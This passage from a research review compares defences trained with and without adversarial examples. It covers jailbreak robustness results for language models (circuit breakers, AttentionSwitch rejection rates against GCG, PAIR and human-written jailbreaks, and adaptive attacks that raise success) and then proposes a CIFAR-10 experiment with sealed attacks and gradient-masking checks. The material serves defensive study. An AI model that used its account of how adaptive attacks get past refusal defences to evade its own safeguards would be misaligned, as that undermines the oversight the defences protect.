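This is the usual min-max adversarial training, applied to activations instead of pixels. No adversarial prompt appears in the training data, so by a strict definition the defence involves no exposure to adversarial examples, but the model still trains against an attack. It should resist any prompt whose effect on the activations is similar to a perturbation no larger than ε. Some of the training may go towards perturbations that no prompt could cause, and a prompt that moves the activations further than ε may still work. Tseng and colleagues suggest the same technique for Go, where the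 main obstacle is finding new attacks efficiently.

Circuit breakers are trained without adversarial prompts or a search for perturbations. The trainer shows the model harmful content and changes its weights so that its activations on that content no longer resemble the original ones. A second term in the loss keeps its activations on ordinary text close to what they were. Because many prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, disrupting how the model produces that answer should work however the attacker words the request. But the trainer still has to choose examples of harmful content, and the defence can fail if an attacker gets the model to produce that content through activations the training did not disrupt.

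Later evaluations found that attackers who adapted to these defences succeeded far more often than the original tests had suggested.

In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model and a defending model learn at the same time, so the attacks keep changing as the defender improves. Models trained this way became robust faster and ended up more robust than models trained against fixed attackers. In the Go experiments, the adversary stayed frozen while KataGo trained against it, and KataGo mostly learned to beat that adversary. Both results suggest that the variety of the attacks matters more than whether the model trains on any.

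### Plain requests compared with attack prompts

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, come closest to a direct comparison for language models, because they changed the harmful training examples while keeping the defence and training settings the same. Their defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects a fifth of the attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and multiplies each one's output by a factor between 1/5 and 5 that depends on the prompt. Training uses only 30 examples: 15 harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 harmless requests paired with normal answers.

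In the main version, the 15 harmful examples come equally from plain requests, jailbreak prompts written by people, and GCG prompts. In the other versions, all 15 come from a single one of these sources. The table gives average rejection rates over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. PAIR is an automated attack that none of the versions trained on. The last column covers nine kinds of harmful prompt, with 235 of each.

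| Harmful training examples | Plain requests | Human-written | GCG | PAIR | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Plain requests only | 99.3% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.44% |
| Human-written only | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.32% |
| GCG only | 99.1% | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 97.18% |
| All three | 99.7% | 88.7% | 97.6% | 92.3% | 96.58% |

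Training on plain requests alone did 0.14 percentage points worse than training on all three sources. Three more training runs of the main version averaged 96.74%, so the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. The classifier that judged the answers disagreed with a human annotator on about 4% of harmful prompts, which is as large as the failure rates in the last column. The version trained on plain requests gave helpful answers to 98.52% of ordinary harmless requests, slightly more than the main version's 97.68%.

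This shows that a language model can learn to resist many attacks without seeing any of them. The models could probably already recognise harmful requests, since they rejected about 90% of plain ones even without the defence. The training may mostly have strengthened this ability.

However, the results don't show that training on adversarial prompts is harmful. The version trained only on human-written jailbreaks had the highest overall rejection rate, and it rejected 98.5% of PAIR prompts, compared with 93.8% for the version trained on plain requests. The version trained only on GCG was best against GCG but slightly worse than the plain-request version against human-written prompts and PAIR. This is consistent with overfitting to one attack, but the differences are less than two percentage points.

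The main version rejected fewer human-written jailbreaks than the plain version did, even though the main version had trained on some. It had only five examples of each kind, so which examples were used may have mattered a great deal.

The attacks in this comparison do not appear to have been adaptive. Obidov and colleagues say the test prompts came from existing collections, and they report adaptive attacks in a separate experiment, where GCG and PAIR worked directly against each defended model. For that experiment they trained the defence only on plain requests. It rejected an average of 85.23% of prompts across the two attacks, compared with about 94.7% for the same two kinds of attack in the table. The share of prompts that got through therefore nearly tripled, from about 5.3% to 14.8%.

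The losses varied widely between models. With the defence, Llama 3.1 rejected 98.30% of adaptive GCG prompts, while DeepSeek's model rejected 71.49%, down from 92.77% of the fixed GCG prompts. The defended models still did much better than the undefended ones, which rejected only 59.2% on average.

Obidov and colleagues did not run the adaptive attacks on the versions trained with attack prompts, so the near tie between 96.44% and 96.58% was shown only for fixed prompts. In Go, every defence seemed close to solving the problem when tested against fixed attacks, and only tests with newly trained adversaries showed how much the defences differed.

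## An experiment that would test the claim

Tseng and colleagues' Go study comes closest to a fair test, but the program trained without attacks was also weaker and had far less training. An experimenter could hold both factors constant with image classifiers, and CIFAR-10 is small enough to keep the computation manageable.

### Five matched networks

The experiment needs at least four kinds of training, and a fifth would make it much more informative:

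1. Ordinary training on clean images.
2. Adversarial training on one attack, such as PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
3. Adversarial training on several attacks, such as ℓ∞, ℓ2 and warping.
4. An exposure-free defence, such as a gradient penalty.
5. The same defence with ℓ∞ PGD examples added to its training.

Comparing the last two networks tests the claim most directly, because they differ only in exposure. If exposure causes overfitting, adding PGD examples should make the defence worse against attacks that neither network was trained on. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they trained DiffPure's diffusion model further on ℓ∞ examples, and robustness to the other norms rose slightly. However, their exposed version also had more training, which could explain the gain. To control for this, the unexposed network should get the same number of extra steps on images with random noise.

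All five networks should share an architecture and a set of clean images. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, trained ResNets of four sizes on perceptual attacks and tested them on many other attacks. The two smaller sizes generally scored higher, and training with a million generated images raised the average score considerably. A difference in size or data could therefore be mistaken for an effect of exposure.

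Computation is harder to match. Ten-step PGD makes each training batch take about eleven times as much computation, so with equal computation the ordinary network trains for about eleven times as many epochs. The simplest rule is to fix the total computation and evaluate each network at its best checkpoint, so that overfitting late in a long run doesn't count against it.

### Sealed attacks

The results form a table with a row for each attack and a column for each network. Before training starts, the experimenter should record which attacks each network will meet:

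| Attack family | Ordinary | One attack | Several attacks | Exposure-free | Exposure-free plus PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Unseen | Trained | Trained | Unseen | Trained |
| ℓ2 | Unseen | Unseen | Trained | Unseen | Unseen |
| Warping | Unseen | Unseen | Trained | Unseen | Unseen |
| Sealed families | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |

The people who build the defences must not know what the sealed attack families are until they have handed over the final weights. This rules out the attacks that papers usually call unseen. For example, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that its purifier kept 65.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under "unseen" ℓ1 attacks and 73.57% under ℓ2 attacks, but Li and colleagues had tested purifiers on the same two norms, with the same budgets, two years earlier.

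A separate team should invent new kinds of perturbation, or draw some in secret from a long list. The team needs full access to the finished networks so it can adapt its attacks to each one. It should also spend the same time on each, since a network attacked for a day will look more robust than one attacked for a month.

### Tuning counts as exposure

Dai and colleagues define a defender's "knowledge set" as every attack the defender uses information about when selecting a model. Under this definition, someone who measures robust accuracy to set a purifier's noise level or pick a checkpoint has used the attack, even if the training data contains no adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues similarly compare a final adaptive attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning. If the designer changes the defence afterwards, it has to be evaluated again with a new attack.

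Tuning can inflate a score in two ways, one of which is luck. Suppose a designer tests 20 configurations, each on a different sample of 1,000 images, and all have a true robust accuracy of 50%. The highest score will be about 53% on average. Retesting the top-scoring configuration on fresh images removes this inflation.

The other is selection for gradient masking, which may have happened with the oscillatory networks. Revealing this problem requires a different attack rather than fresh images.

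The exposure-free network should therefore get its settings from clean images alone. One possible rule is to use the strongest penalty that lowers clean accuracy by no more than three points. A second version, tuned against ℓ∞ PGD, would show how much tuning contributes by itself. The adversarially trained networks may use their own training attacks to choose checkpoints, but only on images held out from the training set. MultiRobustBench is less strict, comparing each defence with reference networks from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, which slightly raises the standard the defences have to meet.

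### Gaps and the accuracy behind them

An ordinary network with 0% accuracy under every attack has a sample gap, an attack gap and a threat gap of zero, so it scores better on these gaps than every adversarially trained network. A weak defence also scores well, because its accuracy is already low and can't fall much further.

A gap can also be small because the measure leaves out most of the attacks. MultiRobustBench has a "stability constant", where lower is better, which compares accuracy under the attacks a defender knew about with accuracy under attacks of nearly the same difficulty. Manifold regularisation, the only exposure-free defence among the 16 models, scored 1.75, while two perceptually trained models with similar clean accuracy scored 4,947 and 5,823. But the only entry in manifold regularisation's knowledge set was "no attack", so the constant compared its accuracy on clean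 images with its accuracy under perturbations that had almost no effect. When Dai and colleagues narrowed the range of difficulty, the constant fell to zero because there was almost nothing left to compare.

The gaps are therefore useful only alongside clean accuracy and accuracy under the worst attack. The experimenter should work out the latter image by image:

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ c(i, a)

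Here n is the number of images, and c(i, a) is 1 if the network classifies image i correctly under attack a and 0 otherwise. Suppose one attack fools a network on only the first half of the test set and another fools it on only the second half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to 0%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this calculation for this reason.

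If the first term of the attack gap used the same ℓ∞ PGD attack for all five networks, the gaps would be comparable, even for the networks trained without an attack.

To measure the threat gap, someone can train a reference network on each sealed family once it is unsealed, and express each defence's accuracy as a percentage of the reference's, much as Kang and colleagues did. MultiRobustBench scores models this way too, and its results show why an average is not enough. The highest average score over its 180 attacks was 67.76, but the highest score on a model's worst attack was 3.30. Since no reference can exceed 100% accuracy, even that model was right at most 3.3% of the time under some attack, which is worse than guessing.

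### Checks for gradient masking

All these measures depend on attacks that work. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds many more checks. The table lists the most useful checks, each with a defence that failed it.

| Check | What should happen | A defence that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one attack step with many | Many steps do more damage | Masked-image purifier with noise: 55.08% accuracy under FGSM, 70.90% under PGD |
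| Compare direct attacks with transferred or gradient-free ones | Direct gradient attacks do more damage | Thermometer encoding: 80% under direct attack, 67% under transferred examples |
| Allow very large perturbations | Accuracy falls to guessing or below | Error-correcting codes: nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 |
| Try many random perturbations | They find nothing the gradient attack missed | Generative classifier: below 50% on MNIST after a few thousand tries |
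| Use more attack steps | Accuracy hardly changes | Diverse ensemble: 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which leaves no useful gradient. The error-correcting defence combines several networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its developers presented the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. But when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image grey, so 40% accuracy at that budget cannot be right. The generative classifier failed partly because its randomness made it misclassify 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any one attempt.

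The remaining sign that Athalye and colleagues describe is that attacks do not become more successful with a larger budget. For a randomised defence, an evaluator should also fix the random numbers and confirm that the attack then succeeds. It is also useful to remove the defence and attack the model without it. If the model still looks robust, something other than the defence is interfering with the attack.

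Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, automated one of these checks. Their benchmark flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points below the level reached by the gradient attacks. It flagged one network, an adversarially trained version of k-WTA, in which each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.40%. The flag was right, but an attack designed for the network was needed to show how weak it was. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

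Passing every check would not prove that a defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls its list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient" and says that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass.

### What adaptive attacks found in thirteen defences

k-WTA was one of the thirteen published defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented, most of which had come with adaptive evaluations. Nine of the thirteen used no adversarial training. k-WTA and ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, came both with and without it. The other two used adversarially trained networks.

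The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for five of the defences. The detector ensemble's threshold allowed it to reject 5% of clean inputs.

| Defence | Adversarial training | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | No | 57% | Under 5% |
| k-WTA | No | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-WTA | Yes | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | No | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net | Yes | 50% | 32% |
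| Mixup inference | Yes | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Detector ensemble | Yes | 55% | 37% |

The size of the gap alone can be misleading. The k-WTA version trained without adversarial examples lost 13 points and the other lost 50, but both ended up with essentially no robustness. The two ME-Net versions had similar losses (20 and 18 points), but the adversarially trained one kept about twice the accuracy.

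Most of the remaining robustness came from adversarial training. Mixup inference averages predictions over blends of the input with other images. Its network had 42.5% accuracy without the blending, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net's architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so its defence made the network less robust. The attack used to train ME-Net was probably too weak against its random deletions.

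ME-Net also provides some evidence that a classifier can gain robustness without training on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the remaining classifier, which had trained on reconstructed images but no adversarial ones. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an undefended network's accuracy normally falls to zero.

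None of this gives a general failure rate for defences trained without adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, most of which did not involve adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues did not select their nine defences this way. The two whose claims held up both used adversarial training, although one had claimed only about 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget.

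A standard attack suite would not be enough for the proposed experiment. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

### How many images and training runs

Suppose a network classifies half of n attacked images correctly. The 95% interval around that figure is

± 1.96 · √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which is about 3.1 points for 1,000 images. For the difference between two networks tested on separate samples of 1,000, it widens to 4.4 points. Comparing the threat gaps of two networks involves four accuracies, and with separate samples the interval grows to 6.2 points. Several of the purification results came from 512 images or fewer, where a single accuracy near 50% already has an interval of at least 4.3 points.

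Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect it. If they disagree on a fifth of 1,000 images, the interval for their difference is about ±2.8 points. Using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images narrows it to ±1.4 points, even if the analysis ignores the pairing.

The differences may well be small. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) surveys training on several threats, redesigned losses, larger models and ensembles, and finds limited gains from all of them. A small test can miss such differences or show ones that aren't real. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, trains a detector of adversarial images on two attacks and tests it on four others. It reports that the detector consistently outperforms its rivals, but on one of the four attacks a rival scored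 94.5% and the new detector 93.5%. Every accuracy in that comparison is a multiple of half a point, which suggests about 200 test inputs. The margin of error on a score of 95% would then be about three points, too large to rank the two detectors.

The experimenter should also train each network several times. If all the networks varied as much as OPL did (a standard deviation of 0.76 points), five runs of each would leave an uncertainty of about 1.1 points in the difference between two of them. Some methods vary far more because an occasional run collapses, so the experimenter should report every run. The randomness of the attack matters much less. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on a network with 62.82% robust accuracy, the standard deviation was 0.016 points.

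### What existing benchmarks supply

RobustBench has more than 120 evaluations under a common protocol and over 80 downloadable models. It tests each model on the kind of perturbation the model was trained for, so it measures part of the attack gap but not the threat gap. It also excludes randomised classifiers, classifiers with zero gradients, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack is reliable for these classifiers, and admit that excluding them could discourage research on them.

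This leaves out many defences trained without adversarial examples, including DiffPure and most other purifiers. Habibi and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the standard tool used by RobustBench, but the main version of their own oscillator network is randomised and would not qualify. A gradient penalty would qualify, which is a good reason to begin with one.

MultiRobustBench measures robustness to perturbations not used in training. Manifold regularisation, its only entry trained without adversarial examples, came third on the worst-attack score, with 2.47, and between fourth and sixth on the average score. It used a small ResNet-18, while the top model on the average score had a larger network and extra data, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of training on adversarial examples. Worst-attack scores this close to zero are also weak evidence of which defence is better.

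Kang and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-UA, includes four attacks that were new in 2019. They were close to sealed then, but defenders have since had years to study them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is broader, with 23 types of perturbation and six datasets, but it also relies on published attacks. These benchmarks could provide the code, the reference scores and the first rows of the table, but the matched networks and the sealed attacks would have to be new.

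### Results that would settle the question

The next table gives invented figures for worst-case accuracy under the sealed attacks in three possible outcomes. With 10,000 test images and five runs of each network, differences of more than about two points would be meaningful.

| One attack | Several attacks | Exposure-free | Exposure-free plus PGD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 45% | 38% | Supports the claim |
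| 30% | 36% | 28% | 37% | Refutes it |
| 30% | 46% | 40% | 41% | Undecided |

In the first row, the exposure-free defence beats adversarial training on one attack and on several, and adding PGD examples makes it worse. In the second, it loses to both, and adding PGD examples helps. In the third, it beats training on one attack but loses to training on several, and adding PGD examples makes no measurable difference. The variety of the training perturbations could explain this third result even if exposure does no harm.

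Some results would be inconclusive whatever the ranking. If the exposure-free network fails a check for gradient masking, its measured accuracy is only an upper bound on its robustness, and the attackers need more time. If its gaps are smaller but its worst-case accuracy is close to that of the ordinary network, the smaller gaps show only the floor effect. A large loss of clean accuracy would also make the comparison harder to interpret, since the adversarially trained networks might become more robust if they were allowed to lose as much.

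The result in the second row would refute the general claim that training a defence without adversarial examples is enough to make it hold up better against unseen attacks. Another defence trained without them might still succeed, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a purifier and with a Lipschitz-bounded network.
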